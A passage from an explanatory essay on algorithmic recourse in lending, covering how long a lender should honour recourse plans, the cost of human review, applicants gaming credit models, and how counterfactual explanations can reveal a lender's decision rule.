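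The lender has to base the percentages on what happened to its past plans, because it can't know how a future model will treat a particular applicant. Until it has recorded enough outcomes to state the percentages honestly, an expiry date with a short list of exceptions would be clearer. Before that date, the lender should bear the risk of routine model updates, since it decides when to retrain and the applicant has no way to prepare. It could refuse the loan if the applicant had faked the change, or if new facts showed that the loan would harm them. In the second case, it could offer a smaller loan instead of making them start again.

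### The institution's objections

The most obvious objection is that human checks take time. At ten minutes each, reviewing 210 flagged plans takes 35 hours, plus the time spent calling applicants and consulting experts. A lender can reduce this by automating the tests and reserving human review for plans that would take an applicant months. Skipping the first step would save little time, because every wrong refusal the lender fails to catch may return as a complaint. Huang and Grote add that the alternatives have drawbacks too. If society relied on independent bodies to certify models as safe, for instance, individuals would have no say in decisions about themselves.

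Institutions also worry that applicants will game the model. A summary of research published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that giving many people counterfactual explanations can make a model's predictions less accurate, which is a good reason to avoid plans that improve only the score. Avasarala and colleagues designed the model and its recommendations together, considering whether each action would make people better applicants. In their experiments, this greatly reduced the incentive to game the model and made its predictions more accurate. In the mathematical model of *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), institutions could also lead applicants to improve for real by combining recourse with checks for cheating. Neither result comes from a working lender, but loan officers already have ways to check a sudden deposit or a new employer.

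Disclosure is harder to deal with. Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals are less likely to reveal trade secrets if the institution limits how many it provides. But applicants can get around a per-person limit by comparing their plans online, and three profiles on the boundary are enough to work out the invented lender's whole rule. Safety margins would help a little, because the plans would no longer lie exactly on the boundary, but the lender should still assume that a rule this simple will become known. The lender loses little from this if applicants can pass only by paying off debt or earning more.
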